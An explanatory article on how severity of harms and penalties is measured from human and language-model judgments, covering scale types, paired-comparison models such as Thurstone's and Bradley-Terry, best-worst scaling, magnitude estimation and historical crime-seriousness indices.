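# Measuring How Severe People and Language Models Judge Harms and Restrictions to Be

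## What does it mean for one harm to be more severe than another?

Severity is how bad a harm or a restriction is for whoever bears it. Courts compare punishments by severity, health services compare illnesses, online platforms compare abusive posts, and companies that build AI systems compare the damage that different errors could do. No instrument measures severity directly, so researchers have long asked people to judge it. More recently they have also asked language models, which are AI systems that write text in reply to a written request. How far anyone can trust the answers depends on the question, who answered it and what kind of number it produced.

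A court might impose a month under a night curfew, a month of home confinement or a month in jail. Someone who says that jail is worse than home confinement, and home confinement worse than the curfew, has only ranked them. Saying that jail is much worse than home confinement, while home confinement is only a little worse than the curfew, is a stronger claim because it also compares the sizes of the gaps. Saying that the month in jail is four times as bad as the curfew is stronger still, because it requires a zero point at which nothing bad has happened at all, and it is far from obvious where to put that point.

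### What severity leaves out

Severity is separate from likelihood. Losing a leg is equally severe whether the chance of it is one in two or one in a million. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a method for judging chatbots' advice, uses separate seven-point scales for how likely a particular user is to be harmed and how bad the harm would be. Questions about severity that leave likelihood open can cause problems because people's judgments of the two are related. *Crime as Hazard* (1985) found that the hazards respondents in Washington state thought less likely were also the ones they thought more serious. This pattern may simply reflect reality, since fatal accidents are rarer than bruises, but a question about severity should still specify that the harm has happened.

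Severity also differs from wrongfulness. A fracture is equally severe whether the driver swerved at the pedestrian or skidded on ice. Criminologists usually ask about the "seriousness" of crimes, a word that mixes the two. Warr (1989), in *What Is the Perceived Seriousness of Crimes?*, analysed a postal survey of Dallas residents with 336 usable replies. People's judgments of a crime's seriousness followed whichever they thought was greater, its wrongfulness or its harmfulness. A substantial minority saw no moral differences between the crimes and judged their seriousness by harm alone.

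The mix of wrongfulness and harmfulness in judgments of seriousness also seems to vary from place to place. Akdeniz (2020), in *What Makes a Crime Serious?*, asked students in Istanbul, two-thirds of them in law programmes, to rate each offence on Warr's list from 0 to 10 for seriousness, then wrongfulness, then harmfulness. Across offences, harmfulness predicted seriousness as well as wrongfulness did, whereas studies in the United States, Ireland and Belgium had found wrongfulness the stronger predictor overall. One sample of students can't settle whether this is a difference between countries, but the results do show that ratings of crime seriousness are not ratings of severity and can't be converted into them without asking about harm separately.

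The punishment that an act deserves is a further question. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing describes in *What is the Crime Harm Index?*, weights each type of offence by the starting point for its sentence. Its designers wanted a measure that had democratic backing, was reliable and cost its users little. The index may be adequate for deciding where to send police officers, but it can't be used to check whether sentences fit the harm, because its weights are themselves based on sentences.

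### Whose judgement?

Someone under home confinement knows what it is like, but only in their own home and with their own temperament. An onlooker can compare many restrictions but has to imagine most of them. In *Harm*, a review of how criminologists assess the harms of crime, Paoli and Greenfield cite research on jury awards and on surveys of what people would pay to avoid a crime as evidence that, when people imagine a loss, they greatly exaggerate most of the suffering it will bring because they underestimate how well people adapt.

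Asking only those who bore the harm is difficult because the same burglary can hurt a vulnerable person more, and for longer. Following every victim for years is impractical, so Paoli and Greenfield accept that some standardising is unavoidable. In *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, the penal theorist Andrew von Hirsch deliberately standardises by judging a penalty by how it typically affects the quality of an offender's life, setting individual sensitivities aside. A claustrophobic prisoner could fairly object to this, but a penal code that accounted for each offender's sensitivities would be hard to draft.

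A language model judging a month in jail is also an onlooker. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models, in the first person, how it would feel to win or lose sums of money. The models readily gave numbers, but Marks and Vollberg warn that these are not evidence that the models feel anything.

A group's average severity rating may not match the judgment of any of its members. *PluriHarms* (2026) had 100 people each rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100, and they disagreed more about requests of intermediate to high harm. Akdeniz found more consensus on the gravest crimes than on the rest. People can also rank harms in the same order but give them different severity ratings. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, four annotators' median harmfulness ratings ranged from 2 to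 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means identical order).

### Order, gaps and ratios

The standard vocabulary for these differences comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which sorts scales by how far one can change the numbers without defeating their purpose. On a nominal scale, numbers are only names, like those on football shirts. On an ordinal scale, their order also has meaning. On an interval scale, the differences between them do too, and on a ratio scale, so do their ratios. Suppose the curfew, home confinement and jail have the values 1, 2 and 4.

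| Scale | Permitted change to each value x | 1, 2, 4 may become | What stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | 1, 4, 16 (squares) | jail is worst, the curfew least bad |
| Interval | ax + b, with a above 0 | 13, 16, 22 (3x + 10) | the order, and the second gap is twice the first |
| Ratio | ax, with a above 0 | 3, 6, 12 (3x) | the order, the gaps, and jail is four times the curfew |

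Squaring the numbers keeps their order but makes the second gap four times the first. Adding 10 to each number keeps the gaps in proportion but shrinks the ratio of jail to curfew from 4 to about 1.7. The ratio between two temperatures also depends on the scale. It is 2 for 20 and 10 degrees Celsius, but about 1.4 for the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68 and 50. Stevens concluded that "twice" has no meaning on an interval scale.

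Researchers had already disagreed about whether felt magnitudes can be measured on a ratio scale. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured at all, and one member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what adding sensations means. Stevens answered that measurement doesn't require addition. If listeners can judge that one tone is twice as loud as another, numbers that respect those judgements form a ratio scale, within the limits of error. The same dispute applies to severity. Nobody can physically combine curfews to make a jail term, so "four times as bad" has to rest on people's judgements of ratios, or on the exchanges they would accept between one harm and another.

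Even the ordinal scale requires that harms can be ranked in a single order. Paoli and Greenfield doubt that this is possible for crime as a whole, because they think no single measure covers loss of life, corrupted government and a damaged environment. Von Hirsch argues that harms to individual people can be compared even when they invade different interests, as burglary and assault do, by what each typically does to a person's quality of life. Paoli and Greenfield accept that such a measure can be consistent among individuals but say that it might mean little across individuals, businesses and governments. Comparisons of severity are therefore best supported when all the harms fall on individual people.

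### The trouble with averaging labels

Many studies ask people to rate severity from 1 to 5 and report the mean. Suppose five people rate a curfew and a ban on using the internet, where 1 is negligible, 2 mild, 3 moderate, 4 severe and 5 extreme. Someone who thinks the steps at the top of the scale are bigger could renumber the labels 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 without changing their order or anyone's answer.

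| Restriction | Ratings, labels 1 to 5 | Mean | Same ratings, renumbered | Mean | Median, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curfew | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 5 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Internet ban | 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 | 2.8 | 1, 2, 2, 5, 9 | 3.8 | 2 |

The curfew is worse by the first mean and the ban by the second. The median (the middle rating) is higher for the curfew under both numberings, and this stability is why Stevens listed it among the statistics proper to ordinal data. If, at every label, at least as many people place item A at that label or higher as place item B there, no order-preserving renumbering can put A's mean below B's. In the example, four people call the curfew at least moderate and only two call the ban that, but the ban has the only "extreme" rating, so which mean is higher depends on the numbers assigned to the labels.

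Stevens wrote that, strictly speaking, means shouldn't be used with ordinal scales, but that the practice is often useful and banning it would do no good; the error grows as the steps become more unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that his typology itself does harm, and that people who use it to guide statistical software overlook both the classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. That is a fair warning against treating scale types as a list of forbidden calculations, but it doesn't remove the reversal in the table.

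The practice is common in current work on AI. *DisaBench* reports mean ratings by category. In *SHARP* (2026), three language models give ordinal severity scores to other models' answers, and the method converts the scores to a range from 0 to 1 before combining them. This conversion doesn't make the steps between the scores equal. By contrast, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a rule that needs only the order of the labels. Clinicians sorted medical errors into none, mild, moderate, severe and death, and when two disagreed, the researchers kept the more severe label.

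### Ways of asking, and what makes an answer good

The main question formats are these:

- Category rating asks the judge to give each harm a label or a number from a fixed set, such as 1 to 5.
- Ranking asks for a whole list in order, from least to most severe.
- Paired comparison asks which of two harms is worse, over many pairs, and a statistical model then turns the choices into a scale.
- Best–worst scaling asks for the most and the least severe item in a small set, so that one answer implies several pairs.
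- Magnitude estimation asks for numbers in proportion to severity, so that a harm twice as bad gets twice the number.
- A trade-off question asks what the judge would give up to avoid a harm, such as money, time or years of life.

Each method has weaknesses. What people say they would pay to avoid a crime depends partly on their wealth, as Paoli and Greenfield note, and people overstate the amount when they don't have to pay it. An item's rating also depends on which other items are shown with it. When two of Marks and Vollberg's models rated sums of money one at a time, the ratings hardly grew with the amount, but they rose almost in proportion to it when the models saw all the sums in one list.

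Reliability is how far a measurement repeats when the judges, the occasion or the sample of items changes. Validity is how far it captures the property it is supposed to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but wrong. Agreement between judges is evidence of reliability, but validity needs separate evidence. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had nine language models rate online comments. On a question about violence, the models agreed well with each other (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, an index on which 1 is perfect agreement). Yet the answer options didn't work as an ordered scale, because the threshold for a higher option was not always above the threshold for the option below it.

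### Why the grade matters

Some decisions require only a ranking by severity. Von Hirsch's "ordinal proportionality" requires that crimes of similar gravity get punishments of similar severity and that graver crimes get harsher ones. It does not settle how harsh punishments should be overall. But he also lets a court choose freely between two non-custodial penalties that are about equally severe. To do that, the court needs severity grades fine enough to show when a long curfew is about as severe as a short home confinement.

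Ranking harms by severity is not enough when the number of people affected also matters. A health service that can prevent either a mild illness in a thousand people or a grave one in ten has to know how much worse the grave illness is. Crime statistics have the same problem. Akdeniz points out that if homicides fall and petty thefts rise by the same number, the total count of crimes stays the same. A platform with few human reviewers has to decide how many insults can wait while the reviewers deal with one incitement to violence.

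The case of a language model's errors shows exactly where the size of the gap enters. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, start from the contrast between a slip in a practice algebra problem and a wrong dose of medicine, which ordinary accuracy scores count alike. They attached a cost L to a wrong answer on each of 15,000 questions, having had language models pick, from sets of four, the questions on which failure would do the most and the least damage. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L, and declining a question that has an answer loses C. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average and declining earns −C, so answering is the better choice when

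p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

When C is 2, the value Lei and colleagues mainly use, a question with L = 5 requires 50% confidence and one with L = 50 requires about 94%. Someone who knew only that an error on the second question was worse would know that it requires more confidence, but not how much more.

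## How do paired comparisons become a severity scale?

One person's choice between two harms shows only which one that person thinks is worse. To estimate how much worse it is, researchers collect many people's choices between the same two harms and look at how lopsided the result is, because people disagree more when the harms are closer in severity. If 90% of people call crime A worse than crime B, but only 55% call B worse than C, then A is probably much further above B than B is above C. The psychologist Louis Thurstone started from this example in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), a study of how serious students thought various offences were.

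Converting percentages into distances also requires an assumption about why choices vary. The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models make slightly different ones.

### Thurstone's model

Thurstone set out the theory in the same year, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. People who compare the same two things repeatedly don't always give the same answer, and he took this to mean that their impression of each thing fluctuates. A month in jail might seem slightly worse on Monday than on Tuesday. In his model, impressions of an item follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on the item's scale value, S, with a spread, or standard deviation, of σ. In each comparison, the person chooses whichever item seems worse at that moment.

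The difference between two such impressions also varies normally, with an average of S₁ − S₂. The share of comparisons that item 1 wins is the part of this new curve that lies above zero. A table of the normal distribution converts the share into z, the number of standard deviations between zero and the curve's centre. A share of 50% gives a z of 0, 84% gives about 1 and 98% about 2. The distance between the items is z times the standard deviation of the difference:

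S₁ − S₂ = z √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two impressions. A gloomy mood may make both penalties seem worse at once, which makes r positive, while the contrast between them may push the impressions apart and make it negative. If every pair had its own r, there would always be more unknowns than percentages to estimate them from. Thurstone therefore described five versions of the law, each of which assumes more than the one before. The simplest, Case V, gives every item the same σ and sets r to zero:

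S₁ − S₂ = z σ√2

Since σ√2 is now the same for every pair, it can serve as the unit of the scale, so the distance between two items is z.

Case V's assumption of equal spreads can fail. In an example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, 71% of judgements favour specimen B over A and 71% favour C over B, but impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of B. The true gap between B and C is then 1.5 times the gap between A and B, although Case V would give equal gaps. This could easily happen with harms too. "Loss of privacy" can mean anything from a nosy neighbour to a camera in the bedroom, so impressions of it probably vary more than impressions of a broken wrist.

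Thurstone's law describes one person who makes each comparison many times. Researchers usually ask many people to make each comparison once, so they have to assume that impressions across the group also follow a single normal curve. Thurstone considered this assumption safe as long as prejudices for or against particular features did not split the group.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. It works with odds. If 84 people in 100 choose jail over home confinement, the odds are 84 to 16, or 5.25 to 1. The model sets the natural logarithm of the odds equal to the difference between the two scale values:

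ln(p / (1 − p)) = s₁ − s₂

where p is the share choosing item 1. This amounts to assuming that the difference between two impressions follows a logistic curve, which looks much like the normal curve but has slightly fatter tails. As in Case V, the spread is the same for every pair.

Suppose 84% of people judge a month in jail worse than a month of home confinement, and 69% judge home confinement worse than a month under a night curfew. Nobody has compared jail with the curfew. Thurstone's model predicts the result of that comparison by adding the two z values. Bradley–Terry predicts it by adding the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds.

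| Pair | Share choosing the first | Thurstone distance (z) | Odds | Bradley–Terry distance (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jail over home confinement | 84% | 0.99 | 5.25 to 1 | 1.66 |
| Home confinement over curfew | 69% | 0.50 | 2.23 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Jail over curfew, predicted | 93% (Thurstone), 92% (Bradley–Terry) | 1.49 | 11.7 to 1 | 2.46 |

The Bradley–Terry distances are larger because the unit is different, but in both models the gap between jail and home confinement is about twice the gap between home confinement and the curfew. Their predictions for the third pair differ by one percentage point, and it would take more than two thousand answers on that pair to distinguish that difference from chance. The choice of model matters more for near-unanimous pairs, where the tails of the curves differ.

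Researchers can test this prediction. If they asked about jail and the curfew and only 75% chose jail, the distance would be 0.67 on Thurstone's scale instead of the predicted 1.49, and no placement of the three penalties on a line would fit all the answers. In his 1929 essay *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, Thurstone argued that nothing should be called a measurement unless the distances along the line add up, within the limits of error, for every pair.

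### Why the odds are not a ratio of severity

Odds of 11.7 to 1 describe how reliably people choose jail over the curfew as more severe, and people can be very reliable about small differences. If 95 people in 100 can tell that a bag of 1.1 kilograms is heavier than a bag of 1 kilogram, the odds are 19 to 1, although the heavier bag weighs only 10% more. The odds therefore don't show that jail is 11.7 times as severe as the curfew. The usual notation can suggest that they do, because many textbooks write the Bradley–Terry model with a positive "strength" for each item, which would be 11.7 for jail and 1 for the curfew.

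The odds also depend on how much people's impressions fluctuate. Suppose jail and the curfew stay as severe as they were, but the respondents are tired and their impressions fluctuate twice as much. The log-odds halve, and the odds of choosing jail fall from 11.7 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. With careful respondents whose impressions fluctuate half as much as they did originally, the odds rise to about 137 to 1. The unit of the scale is the amount of noise in the choices, so a more consistent judge produces a wider scale. If a judge never wavers, such as a language model that gives the same answer every time, we can rank the penalties but can't measure the distances between them.

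Thurstone found a mild case of this in *Influence of Motion Pictures on Children's Attitudes*, his study of how films affect schoolchildren. In May 1929, 240 pupils in Mendota, Illinois, compared 13 offences by underlining the one in each of 78 pairs that they thought deserved the heavier punishment. Eight days later, the morning after a showing of a film about a gambler, they repeated the comparisons. The pupils now judged gambling much more serious. The other offences kept almost the same positions relative to each other, but the whole scale had shrunk to about 95% of its earlier width. Thurstone attributed the shrinkage to boredom with a repeated task, and he stretched the later scale to match the earlier one before comparing them.

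To do that, he had to assume that the offences' true values had stayed the same on average. Boredom is a plausible explanation, but we can't tell from the choices alone whether the pupils had become less careful or had come to see the offences as more alike. Any comparison of the widths of two groups' scales has the same problem. Comparing the relative sizes of the gaps within each scale is safer, because a change in overall noise stretches or shrinks all the gaps by the same proportion.

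Asking people directly for ratios may not avoid the problem. Borg (1988), in *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, had 80 students compare 10 offences in pairs, both by choosing the more serious one and by giving graded ratios for how much more serious it was. The ratios followed the choice percentages so closely that Borg treated them as direct estimates of those percentages. If that is right, someone who says "five times as serious" may partly be expressing how sure they are that the offence is more serious.

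Paired choices also don't determine the zero point. Adding 10 to the values of all three penalties would not change any prediction, so the result is at best an interval scale. Health researchers who turn such choices into disability weights, which express how much health an illness takes away, need further information to set the zero and the unit.

### Nineteen offences in 1927, and again later

For his study of offences, Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago a list of all 171 possible pairs (19 × 18 / 2) of 19 offences, including homicide, kidnapping, forgery, smuggling, libel and vagrancy. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair, guessing when the two seemed equal, and hardly any of them skipped a pair. They had a sheet of definitions because some students in a preliminary trial hadn't known the terms.

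Rape ranked as the most serious offence, followed by homicide. Vagrancy ranked last, and Thurstone set it as the scale's zero. All four sex offences on the list ranked above every property offence. The students were judging seriousness rather than severity, so this order doesn't rank the offences by how badly they hurt their victims.

Thurstone worked out each offence's position from its results against the whole list, so the final order can differ from the result of a single comparison. Rape came first, slightly ahead of homicide, even though 56% of the students chose homicide as the more serious when they compared the two directly. He suggested that unreliable data might explain the discrepancy. With 266 answers, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so 56% is only about two standard errors from an even split.

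Thurstone then checked how well the scale reproduced the original percentages, this time estimating a σ for each offence instead of assuming equal spreads. Seduction had a scale value of 2.273 and a σ of 0.438, and forgery had 1.562 and 0.613. Dividing the difference of 0.711 by √(0.438² + 0.613²) gives a z of 0.94, which predicts that 83% of students would call seduction worse, and 82% did. Other predictions were off by 6 or 7 points, and a few by 8 or 9. Thurstone thought this was as close as anyone could expect from 266 people, which seems fair, since one or two misses of 8 points among 171 pairs could arise by chance.

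A good fit means less when the percentages hardly vary. Revelle's manual for software that fits Thurstone's model gives the example of 100 people who rank items at random. The program's measure of fit is still nearly perfect, because it compares the squared errors with the squared percentages, and random rankings produce percentages near 50%. If the model predicts 50% and the observed share is 55%, the squared error is less than 1% of the squared share. A more demanding test is to fit the scale to some of the pairs and predict the rest.

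Coombs (1967), in *Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later*, repeated the study with a comparable group of American students. According to the summary in Trynes (1993), *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, the two rankings agreed well overall, but rape had dropped to second place, and the other sex offences were judged less serious relative to offences against people and property than before. Women judged offences against people and property relatively more serious than men did. Trynes also reports that a 1977 repetition found that sex offences had continued to fall.

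Each study's scale shows only relative severity, with its own zero and unit, so a fall in the position of sex offences could mean that students minded them less or that they minded the other offences more. Placing vagrancy at zero in every study doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because attitudes to vagrancy may have changed too.

A correlation can compare scales with different units, because stretching or shifting either scale doesn't change it. In *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, Stone (2000) gave 260 college students the same 171 pairs and definitions about seventy years after the original study. The old and new scale values had a correlation of 0.51. Stone called the similarity remarkable and concluded that students' views had been surprisingly stable. That is a generous reading, since a correlation of 0.51 means that the old values account for only about a quarter of the variation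 in the new ones. Bootlegging departed most from the overall pattern, because students judged it much less serious after Prohibition ended.

Researchers still use paired comparisons. In *Measuring Perceptions of Crime Severity*, Shao and Crano (2026) had 227 people compare nine offences taken from American crime statistics. Bare names such as "assault" leave people to imagine how much harm was done, and Trynes tested descriptions that specify it. In a second experiment, 51 people compared milder and graver versions of ten crimes, each described in a sentence or two. The versions differed in the victim's physical injury or financial loss. The crimes' positions shifted systematically with the amount of harm. This result is more informative for measuring severity than the order of the bare names, because the harm changed while the type of crime stayed the same.

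### When choices go round in circles

Someone might call an internet ban worse than a curfew, a curfew worse than a driving ban, and a driving ban worse than an internet ban. This circular triad violates transitivity, the requirement that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. No ranking can reproduce all three judgments.

An occasional circle isn't a concern, because ordinary fluctuation in judgments can produce one when three harms are nearly equal. Circles can also arise because people compare different pairs on different grounds. For example, the internet ban may seem worse than the curfew because of the lost company, the curfew worse than the driving ban because of the lost freedom of movement, and the driving ban worse than the internet ban because of the lost earnings. Asking more carefully won't remove this kind of circle, because the person isn't using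 a single standard of severity.

Counting each respondent's circles shows how consistent their judgments are. Nineteen offences form 969 sets of three. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would produce about 242 circles, because two of the eight possible outcomes for each set are circular. The maximum is 285. The coefficient of consistence is 1 minus the respondent's number of circles divided by this maximum, so someone with no circles scores 1 and the coin-tosser scores about 0.15. A low score may mean that the respondent was careless, but if most respondents score low, the problem is more likely to be the list of harms.

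A group can go round in circles even when none of its members does. Suppose three people rank the restrictions from worst to least bad as follows:

- internet ban, curfew, driving ban
- curfew, driving ban, internet ban
- driving ban, internet ban, curfew

Each person is consistent, but two of the three call the internet ban worse than the curfew, two call the curfew worse than the driving ban, and two call the driving ban worse than the internet ban.

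Conversely, a group's answers can fit a single scale well even though many individuals don't share it, and this is harder to notice. Borg's scale of 10 offences had an excellent fit, and the results resembled those of Thurstone and Coombs. But when he examined individual answers, he found that 69% of the average data combined distinct subgroups, whose members divided the offences into sets that could not be compared in seriousness. He concluded that the scale describes a regularity in the population.

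If 84 people in 100 always judge jail more severe than home confinement and the other 16 always judge the opposite, the 84% describes how opinion is divided, not how much each person's impressions fluctuate. Thurstone's model still converts it into a distance, which may match nobody's view of the gap. Researchers can detect this by asking the same people about the same pair more than once. If each person's answers vary, Thurstone's account of fluctuating impressions is plausible, but if the same people are always in the minority, it would be better to report the groups separately.

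Forced choices can still work when two offences seem equally bad. Trynes reports Borg's objection that people often protest when they have to pick one. But if they guess at random, about half will pick each offence, and the model will correctly place the two together. Guessing becomes a problem when people tend to pick whichever item comes first, a position bias that can also affect language models. Researchers can balance out this bias by showing each pair in both orders.

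### Unanimous pairs and missing links

If everyone judges a broken leg to be worse than a bruise, the share is 100%, and both z and the log-odds are infinite. Unanimity shows that the gap in severity is large compared with the noise, but not how large.

Near-unanimous pairs cause almost as much trouble. In an example Trynes takes from a textbook by Edwards, moving from 50% to 51% changes z by only 0.025, but moving from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.272, about eleven times as much. With 100 respondents, one person's mistake could produce either change. Edwards recommended treating shares of 98% or more, and 2% or less, as missing data. In Trynes's first experiment, 78 students and army personnel compared ten crimes ranging from murder to cannabis use. So many of the percentages were extreme that the analysis needed a version of Case V designed for incomplete data.

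Thurstone suggested giving less weight to extreme percentages. Under his rule, a pair that splits 99% to 1% gets about a ninth of the weight of a pair that splits 55% to 45%. Current software usually fits all the pairs together by finding the scale values that make the observed choices most probable. It can then estimate the distance between the broken leg and the bruise from comparisons with intermediate harms, such as a sprain, that people sometimes judge worse than the broken leg or milder than the bruise.

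This works only if the comparisons connect all the items. If researchers compare illnesses only with illnesses and restrictions only with restrictions, they get two separate scales. They could add 5 to every illness's score without changing the predicted result of any comparison they made, so the data can't show whether asthma is worse than a curfew. A few comparisons between illnesses and restrictions would link the scales, but only if the illness was judged worse in some and the restriction in others. If the illness was judged worse every time, the best-fitting gap between the two groups would be infinite. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a finite score only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has at least one item that was judged worse than an item in the other.

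Some programs avoid infinite values by penalising extreme ones. This produces a usable ranking, but the distance between the two groups then depends partly on how strong the penalty is. Anyone reporting that distance as a measured gap should mention that the penalty affects it.

### Getting more from each question

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of harms. Ten harms make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Researchers don't need an answer for every pair, because a much smaller set can still connect all the harms. They can choose the most useful pairs as the answers come in.

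In the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one answer gives about the distance between two items is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one item is judged more severe than the other. This product is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so an answer about the even pair gives about 25 times as much information. An adaptive design starts with a varied set of pairs, estimates a rough scale, and then concentrates on items that seem close together.

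Using early answers to choose later pairs reduces the number of comparisons needed, but the distance between the mildest and gravest harms is then estimated by adding up many small differences. If there are ten differences, each with an independent standard error of 0.1, the standard error of the whole distance is about 0.32. A harm that is judged more severe in a few early comparisons by chance may also be paired with poorly matched harms for the rest of the study. Setting aside some randomly chosen pairs and checking whether the finished scale predicts their results guards against both problems.

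Best–worst scaling gets several comparisons from one answer. Suppose someone is shown a broken wrist, a week of flu, a sprained ankle and a bruise, and picks the wrist as most severe and the bruise as least severe. The wrist then ranks above the other three, and the flu and the ankle each rank above the bruise. That settles five of the six pairs, leaving only the flu and the ankle undecided. Lei and colleagues used sets of four questions in the same way for *UtilityBench*.

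For a set of k items, one answer determines the order of 2k − 3 of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs. A set of three gives all three pairs, but a set of ten gives only 17 of 45 and requires the respondent to keep all ten items in mind. Sets of four are a reasonable compromise. Showing every pair of Thurstone's 19 offences at least once would take about thirty sets of four, compared with 171 separate questions.

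The simplest way to score a harm is to take the number of times people picked it as most severe, subtract the number of times they picked it as least severe, and divide by the number of times it appeared. This usually gives a sensible order if the design is balanced, so that each harm appears equally often and with a variety of others. If it isn't, a moderate harm can get a high score just by appearing mostly with trivial ones. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the implied pairs accounts for which harms appeared together. But the five pairs from one answer aren't independent, because they come from a single look at the set and can never contradict each other by forming a circular triad. An analysis that counts them as separate choices will make the scale look more precise than it is.

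## Can people say how many times worse one harm is?

The odds from paired choices are not ratios of severity, so a researcher who wants ratios might ask people for them directly, a method called magnitude estimation. Stevens, who also drew up the classification of scales, developed it in the 1950s for sensations such as loudness, and criminologists began using it in the 1960s. It is quick because each item needs only one number instead of comparisons with many other items. Psychologists still disagree about whether the numbers form a ratio scale, as they appear to.

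### How magnitude estimation works

The researcher picks a reference item, the modulus, and gives it a number, such as 10 for a month under a night curfew. Respondents then give each of the other penalties a number in proportion, with no upper limit. A penalty twice as severe gets 20, and a penalty half as severe gets 5. Some researchers leave out the modulus and let respondents choose their own first number. This doesn't change the ratios if people answer in proportion.

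Suppose three people score a curfew as 10 and a month in jail as 40, 100 and 20. Their jail-to-curfew ratios are 4, 10 and 2, which average 5.3. Written as curfew-to-jail ratios, the same answers are 0.25, 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.28 and make jail only 3.5 times as severe. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. It is the cube root of 4 × 10 × 2, or 4.3, and for the reversed ratios it is 0.23, which is 1 divided by 4.3. It also reduces the influence of people who use very large numbers.

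However, a single rating of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and someone may sincerely think a trivial offence isn't serious at all. Researchers then have to forbid zeros or replace them with a small number, and the number they choose affects the result.

### The power law and cross-modality matching

Stevens found that magnitude estimates of a sensation, S, usually follow a power of the physical intensity, I:

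S = kIⁿ

Here k depends on the units and n on the type of sensation. Multiplying the intensity by a given factor multiplies the estimate by a fixed factor, whatever the starting intensity. On the standard loudness scale, which Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) cite in their test of Stevens's method, loudness doubles with every 10-decibel increase. Since 10 decibels is a tenfold increase in intensity, n is about 0.3. For the length of a line, n is close to 1, so a line twice as long looks about twice as long.

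Most harms have no physical intensity to plot the estimates against. For these, Stevens checked the estimates with cross-modality matching, in which people express severity through something other than numbers. They might draw a line as long as a penalty is severe, or adjust a tone until its loudness matches the severity. If jail is four times as severe as a curfew, the line for jail should be four times as long, and the tone should be 20 decibels higher, because loudness doubles with every 10 decibels.

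People can say how many times worse one harm is than another, even in complicated cases. In *Capital Punishment Debate*, a study with a quota sample from the Boston area, respondents drew lines to rate the seriousness of crimes described in detail. The method produced usable scales for both crimes and punishments, and capital and non-capital offences were thoroughly mixed in seriousness. *The Severity of Intermediate Penal Sanctions* (1995) applied the same method to 32 sentences of six types, from fines to imprisonment.

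Agreement between numbers and lines is good evidence that people don't produce numbers haphazardly, but it can't show that their ratios are correct. If estimates of loudness have the exponent a and estimates of line length the exponent b, then the lengths that people match to tones should grow with the exponent a/b. Suppose everyone squares the true ratios, so that a sensation three times as strong gets a number nine times as large. Both exponents are then twice their true values, and a/b is unchanged. The matches would come out exactly as predicted even though every ratio people gave was wrong.

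The reasoning behind the check also assumes that a single scale of subjective intensity underlies comparisons between different senses. Stevens long made this assumption, according to *About cross-modal commutativity in magnitude production*.

### Sellin and Wolfgang's crime index

The FBI's crime index counted offences, giving a murder no more weight than a theft. Counting murders separately would help, but it wouldn't provide an overall measure. In *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang tried to obtain weights from people's judgements. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics reviewed their work favourably in *The National Survey of Crime Severity* (1985), but Wolfgang was the report's lead author, so the review isn't independent.

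Sellin and Wolfgang wrote 141 one-sentence descriptions of offences on cards. After a pilot with 17 raters, they collected judgements from juvenile court judges, police officers and students. For the final index, students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 21 of the offences, using both an 11-category scale and numbers of their own choosing. Sellin and Wolfgang told raters to judge by their own views, not by the law or what a court would do.

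Each offence's score was its average rating divided by the average rating for stealing one dollar. Pease, Ireson and Thorpe (1975) give an example in *Modified Crime Indices for Eight Countries*. If stealing one dollar has an average rating of 17 and stealing fifty dollars has an average rating of 34, then stealing fifty dollars scores 2.

In 1975 Robert Figlio found that students gave offences scores about half as large as students had in 1964, but the ratios between the offences had stayed fairly stable. This supports reading the scores as ratios, because people who choose an arbitrary starting number and then answer in proportion should give different numbers but similar ratios.

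Comparisons between countries are less reassuring, because two groups' estimates can correlate closely and still differ greatly in their ratios. Tarald Kvålseth asked 25 Norwegian students to judge similar offences in 1980, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with those of Harvard students. But the exponent linking the two sets of estimates was 0.60, so when the Norwegians rated one offence 10 times as serious as another, the Harvard students rated it only about 4 times as serious.

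Pease and his colleagues objected to a comparison of eight countries that André Normandeau had compiled. An assault that causes death scored 26 in the United States, 51 in England, 8 in Taiwan and 117 in the Belgian Congo. Each country's score for stealing a dollar is set to 1, so any disagreement about that theft changes all the other scores. The English therefore did not necessarily mind killing twice as much as Americans did, even though their score was about twice as high. Suppose people in two countries both rate a fatal assault 1,000, but the theft averages 10 in one country and 20 in the other. The assault then scores 100 in the first country and 50 in the second, even though they disagree only about the theft.

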